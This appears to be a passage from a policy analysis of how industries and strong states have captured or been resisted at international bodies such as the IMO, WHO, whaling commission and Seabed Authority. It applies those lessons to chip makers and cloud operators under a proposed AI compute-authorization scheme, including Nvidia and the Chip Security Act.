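At the committee's spring 2026 meeting, 55 countries supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to IFSMA's *Progress with Net Zero Framework*. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework also came through the September talks largely intact. In November Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said that it "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced". She later told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states of consequences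 worth "billions of dollars" if they backed it, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

The committee did not hold the adoption vote planned for December 4. It used the day to finish its own talks, which produced a three-page outline of a replacement. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single standard would replace the two standards at first and split into two later, and the emissions targets are open to negotiation again. Instead of paying into the fund, companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

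Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate its implementation (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This fits Prehn's finding that the IMO rarely settles a disputed question, even when a majority agrees, unless members dislike the status quo or fear that another institution will make the rule. In 2011, however, the committee voted to adopt energy efficiency rules despite fierce resistance from China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

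### Threats and economic objections

The framework's opponents had real economic reasons. Shipping runs almost entirely on oil, so a rule that replaces oil hurts the countries that sell it. Many other governments worry about anything that makes trade more expensive. Zaritsky and Patrick cite researchers who doubt that the fees would cover the rewards for clean fuel. A shortfall would leave little money for poorer countries. Some delegations also argued that mandatory payments don't belong in MARPOL's air-pollution rules, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

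American objections combined principle with commercial interest. President Trump rejects any global tax, and under the framework ships would pay into an international fund that Washington doesn't control. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports that DiBella's agency put the cost to shipping at $53 billion to $265 billion a year. An IMO assessment implies a much smaller burden on the United States, about $15 per American a year by 2030. DiBella also wants any alternative to the framework to count liquefied natural gas as a compliant fuel. The United States exports more of that gas than any other country, and the change could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to its producers.

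Most of these interests already existed in April 2025, so they can't easily explain why some governments voted for the framework that month and for delay in October. The threats explain that change better, but the decision itself was also different. April's vote was a provisional approval, while October's would have been close to final, and governments may look harder at a rule when it is about to bind them. A readout by University College London researchers, republished by India Shipping News as *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, calls American and Saudi pressure central but not the full explanation. The votes alone don't show how many governments gave in, because a government that yielded to a threat would rather cite economic doubts, and one that had such doubts may be happy to let Washington take the blame.

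The large registries were especially exposed. If American ports charged or turned away ships flying the Liberian flag, their owners could move them to another registry, and Liberia would lose the registration fees. The tonnage that gives these countries influence at the IMO also makes them easy to threaten. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that large flag states joined the opposition, but does not give each state's reasons. Winning over a few of them would help any government seeking objections from states with more than half of the world's tonnage.

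Many shipping companies wanted an agreement. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organizations urged governments to settle on a workable global framework (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). The ICS, which InfluenceMap had described as the leading obstacle in 2017, was disappointed by the delay and said investors urgently needed certainty. Shipping companies can pass most of a uniform charge on to their customers, and they fear differing regional rules that charge them twice for the same emissions. But "workable" is vague, and some of the 107 may prefer the weaker outline.

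The split between shipowners and governments helps show who has power at the IMO. If shipping companies controlled the IMO, they would probably have obtained a global rule by now. Oil and gas exporters did better, with help from governments that shared their interests.

### Stone's theory of informal governance

The political scientist Randall Stone's 2011 book *Controlling Institutions* explains how strong states control organizations whose rules appear fair. It covers the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the European Union. Formal rules, such as voting shares, often give the strongest state less control than it has the power to demand. It accepts them because weaker states would not join otherwise. In return, the weaker states tolerate informal practices that let the strongest state override the usual procedure when its stakes are high. At the IMF, for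 example, the United States has used its informal access to management to soften loan conditions for borrowers it considers important.

A state has leverage when it can get much of what it wants alone or through other partners. It loses little if the organization fails, so other members make concessions to keep it involved. Stone's theory predicts that a strong state will accept routine defeats and intervene only on important issues, and that intervening too often will damage the organization.

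The IMO fits the first part of the theory well. The United States has one vote, and its registry ranked 22nd in the world in 2018, so it had little formal power to block an amendment on its own. It has much more power outside the IMO because most shipping nations need access to its ports and market.

The rest fits Stone's theory less well. Walking out is the clearest use of an outside option, and when the Americans tried it in April 2025, 63 delegations went ahead without them. The later threats were to punish other members, which is closer to coercion than to the tacit bargain Stone describes. They were also public, whereas Stone's examples mostly involve quiet influence on an organization's staff. And the United States still needed a majority under the formal rules to get its delay. Whether the stakes were high enough is hard to judge independently. They look low at $15 per American, but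 high if one counts gas exports or the precedent of a global tax. Inferring high stakes from the intervention itself would make the theory impossible to refute.

By Carpenter and Moss's tests, the evidence of capture by a state is stronger here than at the ITU or FATF. The IMO's own 2023 target is the benchmark, the December outline moves away from the plan for meeting it, and American officials announced their intentions. But the shift may not last, because members will negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could still restore most of what it removed.

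A government that wanted to keep its AI data centers running under Buterin's scheme could not rely on delay the way the United States did in shipping. But it could make the same kind of threats against members of the signing institutions, and equal votes would not protect countries that depended on its market or its chips.

Other governments can also act outside the IMO. The European Union already charges ships for carbon emissions on voyages to its ports, and the ICS wants IMO measures to replace such charges. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island nations could take their case to other forums, such as the International Court of Justice, according to Carbon Brief. If enough governments act without the IMO, defeating a single global price may leave the United States facing several regional ones.

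## Three bodies that resisted or reversed industry influence

Governments can block or reverse an industry's influence over an international body. They wrote rules to keep tobacco companies out of the WHO's tobacco treaty. Countries without whaling fleets took control of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), and members of the International Seabed Authority voted out a leader whom critics considered too close to mining companies. But whaling nations and a mining company later found ways to operate outside the bodies that had restrained them.

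### Tobacco companies at the WHO

The companies that controlled ISO's cigarette tests had no similar control over the WHO, which they saw as one of their leading enemies. In 1999 Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland asked a committee under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, to search the companies' internal documents from the American lawsuits for attempts to influence the WHO. The committee published its findings in the WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), often called the Zeltner report.

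In November 1988 top executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan that listed 26 threats to the industry, with the WHO's tobacco program first. Companies paid consultants who were also working for the WHO and lobbied delegates from developing countries to resist its tobacco resolutions. One document proposed using an association of tobacco growers as a "front" for the industry's lobbying of developing countries at the WHO. Companies also tried to turn the FAO against the WHO by stressing tobacco's economic importance.

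Tobacco companies spent millions of dollars trying to stop or influence a study of passive smoking by the WHO's cancer agency. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16 percent, but the result was not statistically significant. When the study came out in 1998, the industry presented it as evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

The documents leave little doubt about what the companies intended, but it is less clear how much they achieved. The committee found that some tactics had worked and some had failed, and it could not tell whether others had worked. It thought the companies had done significant harm but could not measure it. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*, Philip Morris and British American Tobacco replied that the report misrepresented their past activities.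 The evidence that the companies tried to capture the WHO is much stronger than the evidence that they succeeded, since the WHO never stopped campaigning against smoking.

The report appeared as governments were preparing to negotiate the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet, cited the report's findings in a resolution, and the negotiators included Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008 the parties unanimously adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which explain how. Officials should meet the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should not accept laws that the industry has helped to draft, and they should not put its employees on delegations to the treaty's meetings. State-owned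 tobacco companies should get the same treatment. A similar rule on delegations at the IMO would have removed eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 delegates in July 2017.

The guidelines are weaker than they sound because almost all of their recommendations use the word "should", and governments apply them only as far as national law allows. In 2013 Zeltner said that little had changed since his report and that the industry was still manipulating policy (Ngo, 2013, *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*).

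The parties' November 2025 conference in Geneva produced evidence of both compliance and evasion. *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a catalogue by the watchdog Tobacco Tactics, describes a group of Brazilian parliamentarians and tobacco industry representatives who traveled to Geneva but could not get into the sessions and met Brazil's ambassador instead. Brazil has a large tobacco industry, yet its delegation proposed stronger action against nicotine addiction from new products such as e-cigarettes. Honduras, however, invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International to a meeting whose stated aim was "coordinating the country's position". The Honduran government described the meeting on its own website, which suggests that it expected few consequences for ignoring the guidelines.

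Saint Kitts and Nevis countered Brazil's draft with one closer to the industry's position. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that the parties debated new products for many hours, reached no consensus and postponed the question to 2027. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters also failed. The parties did, however, agree to non-binding calls for stronger action on the industry's legal liability and on pollution from tobacco products. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organization, called the delegations' composition "a bit out of control".

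A delegation may take the industry's side without having yielded to pressure. E-cigarettes probably harm smokers less than cigarettes do, and a government could sincerely want smokers to switch. Industry representatives complain that the treaty's meetings are secretive and closed to dialogue, according to Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*. Excluding the industry is harmful if officials miss useful evidence, but under the guidelines governments should require companies to submit information, which reduces that risk.

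The evidence that Article 5.3 improved health is indirect. The share of the world's adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth by the early 2020s. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws, all of which the treaty promoted, probably explain part of the fall. But tobacco use was already falling in many rich countries, and nobody can observe what the treaty would have achieved if its parties had let tobacco companies help shape policy.

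### The whalers' commission and its new members

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) began work in 1948 and within three years had ten members, all with commercial interests in whaling (Dippel, 2015, *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*). Its treaty calls for conserving whales to allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry". For decades the commission achieved neither conservation nor orderly development. It set its Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", where one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales or six sei whales, so whalers had a reason to pursue the largest species even as it became rare. The commission kept the quota too high after its own scientists had warned that it was unsustainable, and one population after another collapsed.

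This looks like capture by the standard of the commission's own treaty. But it also hurt the whalers, who destroyed the whale stocks their industry depended on. Each country feared that if it caught fewer whales, its competitors would catch the rest. All of them wanted a high quota, so their rivalry did not protect whales.

Membership grew rapidly from 1976 to 1982. Most of the new members were wealthy countries with no commercial whaling, but several small island states also joined. Conservation groups reportedly paid some new members' dues and travel costs, which Michael Tillman, a former American commissioner, later called "common knowledge." Opponents of whaling thus faced accusations of buying votes before Japan did.

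At the International Whaling Commission's July 1982 meeting in Brighton, England, the leading opponents of whaling chose a proposal from the Seychelles that would end commercial hunting after three years. Japan and the Soviet Union warned that a ban would break up the commission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting*. The proposal needed three-fourths of the votes cast for and against, and members adopted it by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It would have failed if two of the 25 had voted no.

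The threat to leave did win the whalers a concession. A staff report printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) says that some countries feared the whaling nations would leave together, so the ban's supporters had to compromise. The commission set the 1983 quotas about 6,000 whales above its technical committee's recommendation, and only about 2,000 below the existing limit of about 14,000.

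The proposal set the catch limit for every commercially hunted stock at zero, so resuming whaling requires a three-fourths majority to raise the limit for each stock. The same threshold that had protected whaling before 1982 now protects the ban. Buterin's weekly signatures would likewise make deadlock favor restriction.

The treaty lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. American law discouraged objections. A country that undermined the commission's work could automatically lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could also restrict its fish exports to the United States. Japan later withdrew its objection under this pressure. The United States threatened other countries much as it did at the IMO in 2025, but here it was helping to enforce a majority decision.

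Legal commercial whaling fell from thousands of animals a year to hundreds, and some species, such as humpbacks, have recovered strongly. The ban was only one cause, because demand for whale products was shrinking and overhunting had already made many hunts unprofitable. Whaling nations argue that the ban departs from the commission's purpose. Norway pointed out in 1982 that the treaty requires decisions to rest on scientific findings, and some stocks might support a small hunt. A permanent ban also does little for the "orderly development" of whaling, which is one of the treaty's goals. Anyone who accuses the early whalers of capture for neglecting the treaty's conservation goal has to explain why opponents of whaling may neglect this one. Their best answer is that decades of overhunting and false data justified caution.

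### Japanese aid and votes on whaling

Japan tried to change the commission as its opponents had, by bringing in new members. Membership rose from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. By 2005, the pro-whaling bloc included 25 members that received foreign aid, among them landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries official, said in 2001 that Japan lacked military power and that "our means is diplomatic communication and Overseas Development Assistance", Inter Press Service reported.

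Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, compared Japanese aid with the votes of 26 developing countries between 1999 and 2004. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman also studied the link between aid and votes. Dippel considers the evidence in both studies weak. When he reran them, their results did not hold when he adjusted for lasting differences between countries or for correlation between observations of the same country.

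Dippel's own study instead compares changes in Japanese aid with changes in aid to the same country from the United States, Britain and France, which opposed whaling. A general increase in what donors give a country therefore can't explain the result. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per inhabitant in the year after a country joined the pro-whaling bloc and by another $9 the year after that, then stayed about $18 higher. For a country of 50,000 people, that is about $900,000 a year. Small Caribbean islands account for much of the effect.

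Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per inhabitant. Because it had started to fall before the countries joined Japan's bloc, Dippel can't say how much of the drop was punishment. Some countries may have turned to Japan because they were losing Western aid. Japan's aid increases came after the countries joined, which is more suspicious. Still, neither the aid figures nor Komatsu's remark proves that a particular government sold its vote. Japan may also give a country more aid after it joins the bloc because their relations have improved in general.

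If Japan did buy votes, they did little to expand whaling. In 2005 Japan needed a three-fourths majority to lift the ban, but members voted 29 to 23 against lifting it, according to CBS News' *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld*. A year later, Japan's bloc won a simple majority for a declaration criticizing the commission's approach, but the declaration changed no catch limits.

Japan left in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its coastal waters, according to the campaign group EIA. Norway, which kept its objection to the ban, kills more than 500 minke whales a year. These hunts undo part of it. But Japan had also whaled on a large scale as a member, under scientific research permits, and it gave up its Antarctic hunt when it left. Leaving may therefore have helped Antarctic whales while removing outside limits on hunting near Japan.

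The remaining members are still deadlocked. At their 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution toward allowing commercial whaling again, with support from Palau, Saint Kitts and Nevis and others. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the resolution was dropped on the last day. *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic again fell short of the necessary majority.

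### The Seabed Authority and mining companies

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its roughly 170 members are parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States never joined. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts. Companies mainly want to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority must organize mining for the benefit of humanity and also protect the marine environment, so, like Codex, it has aims that can conflict.

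Its rules give mining companies two advantages. First, a private company needs a member state to sponsor it, and it can choose a small country that lacks the staff to supervise it closely. Second, an unusual voting rule favors approval. The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts that meets mostly in private, reviews each application. If it recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority within each of the Council's interest groups.

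In August 2022 the New York Times reported, citing emails and other internal documents, that the Authority's secretariat had been giving data on valuable seabed areas since 2007 to executives of what became The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The secretariat later set some of those areas aside for the company, according to the newspaper. They came from a reserve meant for developing countries, which the company could enter because small Pacific states sponsored it. The Authority denied wrongdoing. Michael Lodge, who became its secretary-general in 2017, had also appeared in a promotional video for the company. In 2023 the German government complained that Lodge was interfering in the members' decisions, which he denied.

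If the newspaper's account is right, the secretariat favored one company in a way that may have harmed the countries the reserve was for. Capture of the Authority itself is harder to show, because the company did not get the decision it most wanted. In 2021 Nauru, one of the company's sponsors, invoked a treaty clause that gave the Council two years to finish the rules for commercial mining or else consider applications without them. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules. Members were already resisting while Lodge was in office, and the Council declared that mining should not begin until it had adopted the rules.

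Kiribati, another of the company's sponsors, nominated Lodge for a third term in 2024. His opponent was Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who promised more transparency. The New York Times reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested Carvalho withdraw in exchange for a senior job at the Authority. Lodge denied any part in such an offer. On August 2, 2024, Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34.

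The size of Carvalho's majority suggests that many governments shared the complaints about the secretariat, not just a few environmentally minded ones. The election's effect on mining is uncertain. The Council failed to agree on mining rules in 2025, her first year, but it had failed under Lodge too. By then, nearly 40 governments had called for a moratorium or a pause, and they would have made quick approval difficult under either leader.

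The Metals Company sought permission from the United States instead. On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 law that Congress had passed as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect. Five days later the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine nodules in the Pacific. Carvalho said that no country could lawfully authorize mining in international waters outside the Authority. In July the Council asked its experts to examine whether contractors that sought such permits were breaking their obligations.

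In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) finished a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial recovery in a single procedure, and The Metals Company filed a larger application under it. By then the United States had a complete licensing system that did not require the Authority's consent, and Carvalho's election gave her no power over it.

Even with an American permit, the company would depend on partners in other countries. It planned to use a collection ship operated by Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, and to have the nodules processed in Japan. Both countries belong to the Authority, and the Law of the Sea Convention forbids its parties to recognize seabed rights acquired outside its rules. If Switzerland and Japan applied that provision strictly, the company would need partners elsewhere. Allseas and the Japanese processor are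 implementers too, and their governments may have more control over the outcome than the Authority does.

### Industry experts at the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol took almost the opposite approach from the tobacco treaty by including industry experts on its technical panels. Governments agreed on the protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics cleaning. The panels advise the parties on how quickly users can replace each chemical. Many panel members came from companies that made or used the chemicals, yet the controls became stricter. The original agreement would have halved rich countries' use of CFCs by 1998, but in 1990 the parties decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

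One reason was that DuPont, the largest producer, could make money from substitutes. It made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, a cheap product with many competitors. It expected to sell new chemicals at higher prices, but only if regulation forced customers to switch. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. As with the costs of drug approval, a strict rule benefited a large company, but in this case it also benefited the public.

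Producers also could not control the panels' view of what was possible, because their customers had seats on the panels. Electronics companies used CFCs to clean circuit boards but had no stake in CFC sales. Their engineers found that water-based cleaners worked, or that a different soldering process made cleaning unnecessary. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the panels helped drive the treaty's progress by showing that users could cut their use faster than governments had assumed.

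Membership rules made it harder for any one company to exploit its expertise. Governments nominate the experts, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The panels mix producers, users, officials and academics. They assess what is feasible, and governments decide on the controls. CORESTA, by contrast, both developed the cigarette tests and supplied many of the people at ISO who approved them.

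The panels worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to sterilize soil. Strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement for many uses, and the United States pressed for exemptions on their behalf. Rich countries were supposed to stop using the chemical in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The treaty and much of the panel system were the same as for CFCs, so the difference probably came from the lack of substitutes and from users who stood to lose from the phaseout.

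### Causes of reversal and the cost of leaving

Exposing internal documents helped in the tobacco and seabed cases, but only because member states were in a position to act on them. The WHO's members were about to write a treaty, and the Seabed Authority's were about to hold an election. The decline of whales was public knowledge for many years before it changed the IWC's decisions, because the countries with votes were the ones hunting whales.

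Recruiting new voters is probably the most powerful of the causes, and also the easiest for the other side to copy. The whaling ban survived Japan's recruitment of new members because changing it required a three-fourths majority. Under a simple majority, whichever side recruited the most countries in a given year could have rewritten the catch limits. The Seabed Authority's election depended instead on existing member governments that had no mining company to protect and took an interest in who ran the secretariat.

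A rule that excludes industry makes sense when regulators want to shrink the industry and can get their information elsewhere. Institutions that authorized the use of AI hardware could not copy the tobacco rule in full, because they would need access to unreleased models and chip designs. They could still keep company employees off delegations and publish records of their meetings with companies. The ozone panels suggest that industry experts are less dangerous when some of them work for customers or for makers of substitutes. AI probably has no equivalent, because the customers of AI companies mostly want more computing power.

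The ozone treaty also dealt with exit better than the other three bodies. It restricted members' trade with nonmembers in CFCs and some products containing them, so a producer gained little by moving to a nonmember. The whaling ban relied on American fishing sanctions, which lost much of their force as the United States gave foreign fleets less access to its waters. The Seabed Authority has no comparable trade penalty, and the alternative permits come from the United States, which once punished other countries for ignoring the IWC.

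## Chip makers and cloud operators: the firms that would carry out compute authorization

The institutions in Buterin's scheme would depend on private companies even more than The Metals Company depends on its Swiss and Japanese partners. The institutions could issue or withhold a weekly signature, but chip makers would have to build the part that checks it. Cloud operators would have to report how many machines contain that part and what those machines are doing. If these companies did the work badly or dishonestly, even an uncorrupted decision by all three institutions might have no effect.

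### From chip design to usage records

A series of companies would have to carry out an authorization rule before it could stop any computation. China is building a separate supply chain, though some of its factories still use imported machines.

| Link | Main firms outside China | Main firms in China | What authorization would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Huawei | A circuit that checks signatures |
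| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | Chips that match the approved design |
| Factory machinery | ASML, Tokyo Electron | Naura and other toolmakers | Sales records that reveal new factories |
| Firmware and signing keys | The chip designers | Huawei | Updates that leave the check in place |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Huawei, Inspur | Records of where machines go |
| Data-center operation | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, state telecom operators | Access for inspectors |
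| Usage records | The operators and their customers | The operators and their customers | An honest account of what ran |

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped chips with the combined computing power of 2.96 million H100s, one of its own models, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. That was 65.5 percent of the total. Google's 976,000 H100 equivalents made up about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon had about 5 percent each, and Huawei's 132,000 came to 3 percent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These shares give about 4,800, and the 2023 American merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

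Fabrication is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for their main AI chips, so TSMC's factories produced nearly everything in Voronoi's count except Huawei's 3 percent. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The manufacturer signs it with a secret key, and the chip rejects firmware without that signature. Manufacturers need to be able to update firmware to repair security flaws. But a company that can change a chip's firmware may also be able to change how the chip handles the three institutions' signatures. Unless the design prevented this, the manufacturer would in effect be a fourth signatory, even though no treaty had appointed it.

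Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google held the most, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. An inspector could compare Nvidia's record of sales to Microsoft with Microsoft's inventory, but Google would supply both records for its own chips. TSMC's production figures might provide a partial outside check.

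No outsider has a complete register of AI chips, so Epoch AI infers who owns them from analysts' estimates, financial disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large data centers. Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to know how it is used. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator who had located every chip would still need the operators' records to learn which ones were training a powerful new model.

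An authorization scheme could not easily do without Huawei, even though its share is small. Suppose Huawei supplied 3 percent of all installed capacity, as it did of that quarter's shipments, and a pause cut everyone else's capacity by 99 percent. Huawei's chips would then provide about three quarters of the computing power still running. With a 90 percent cut, they would provide nearly a quarter. The deeper the pause, the more a country would gain by staying out, so China's government would have a strong exit threat even though its manufacturers are far behind.

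### The structural power of business

Compute authorization is easier to imagine because a few companies could equip almost all the world's new AI hardware for it. That concentration also gives each company a great deal of power over the terms.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that a government can forbid a company to do something but usually can't order it to invest. Officials need that investment because voters punish them when jobs disappear, so they listen to business even when nobody lobbies them. In a 1982 essay, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes unwelcome reforms automatically. Companies that expect lower profits invest less, without having to conspire or even intend to pressure anyone.

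Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If equipment worth $1 trillion lasts five years, a pause that idled 90 percent of it for one year would waste about $180 billion of its value, not counting lost sales. This is a rough illustration, since buildings last longer than chips. Lenders, shareholders, construction workers and finance ministers would all have reasons to oppose such a pause, and most of them would not need an AI company to prompt them.

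Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that managers usually win on technical subjects that voters ignore, because managers have the expertise and politicians gain little by acquiring it. Their advantage shrinks when the subject becomes prominent. The design of a signature-checking circuit is a technical subject that very few voters are likely to follow.

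Companies can also use their structural power deliberately, as Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found in comparing the 2008 bank rescues. American officials pressed healthy banks as well as weak ones to accept public money, which helped taxpayers get better terms. British officials could not do the same to HSBC, which earned most of its profits abroad. A company can refuse a regulator if it can do without that regulator's market. Nvidia could hardly refuse the United States, but an international institution has no market, so it would have to rely on governments for leverage.

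Refusing openly would be risky for a chip maker, which would have easier ways to resist. Its engineers would probably help write the specification for the trusted chip, as equipment makers do at 3GPP, and could favor a design that rivals found hard to build. The company could also say that the authorization check must wait for the next generation of chips, which may be years away, or charge so much for it that governments reconsidered. These tactics would work best before the scheme began, because during a deadlock all chips would keep running without the check.

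### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Congress's attempt to track exported chips is the closest test so far of the industry's cooperation. On May 15, 2025, eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the bill would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their AI chips before exporting them. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling.

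Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts told Reuters the same. Foster also wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license, which is much closer to Buterin's proposal than tracking is.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this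 account. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not reply when MIT Technology Review, which first reported the story, asked about it.

Both statements could be sincere. A trade association also speaks for companies with less capable products, and a feature that works in a laboratory may fail across millions of machines. But trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before the law could take effect, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, pointed out that nobody can get that proof without deploying it. An international institution would hear similar arguments from chip makers and would need its own chip engineers to judge them.

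Nvidia already had software that did part of the job. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power) outside the United States to use the tool so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits.

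The requirement is a real but limited concession. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-center chips. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, the tool would cover only about a sixth of the capacity Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it would not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

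The politics had changed a great deal since March, though the technology had not. In November news organizations reported that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates told Reuters the news made new chip laws more likely. Nvidia announced its new requirement the day before Huang's first interview with congressional committees. This fits Culpepper's theory well, because the company's influence shrank when a technical subject became front-page news.

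On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. This was the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). None of the three bills was law by December 4. Before Scott's decision became public, the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

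The Chip Security Act now allows for mild requirements. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept facility inspections, a signal from the chip, or a company's own attestation, which is much weaker evidence than a signal. The sponsors may have added these options to satisfy chip makers, which would be dilution, or to cover older chips that can't report their location. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips and a check of that license before a chip could connect.

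### Selling chips to China

Nvidia's position on export limits has also changed. Faisal reports that in 2025 the company lobbied, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, an earlier export measure, from the defense bill. Jim Banks, the senator behind the measure, said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him and now said it was in favor. Huang also acknowledged there that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

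Nvidia and the White House both wanted the Gain AI Act removed in 2025, so its removal doesn't show how much Nvidia's lobbying achieved. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The Commerce Department then stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to consider each one separately. The fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

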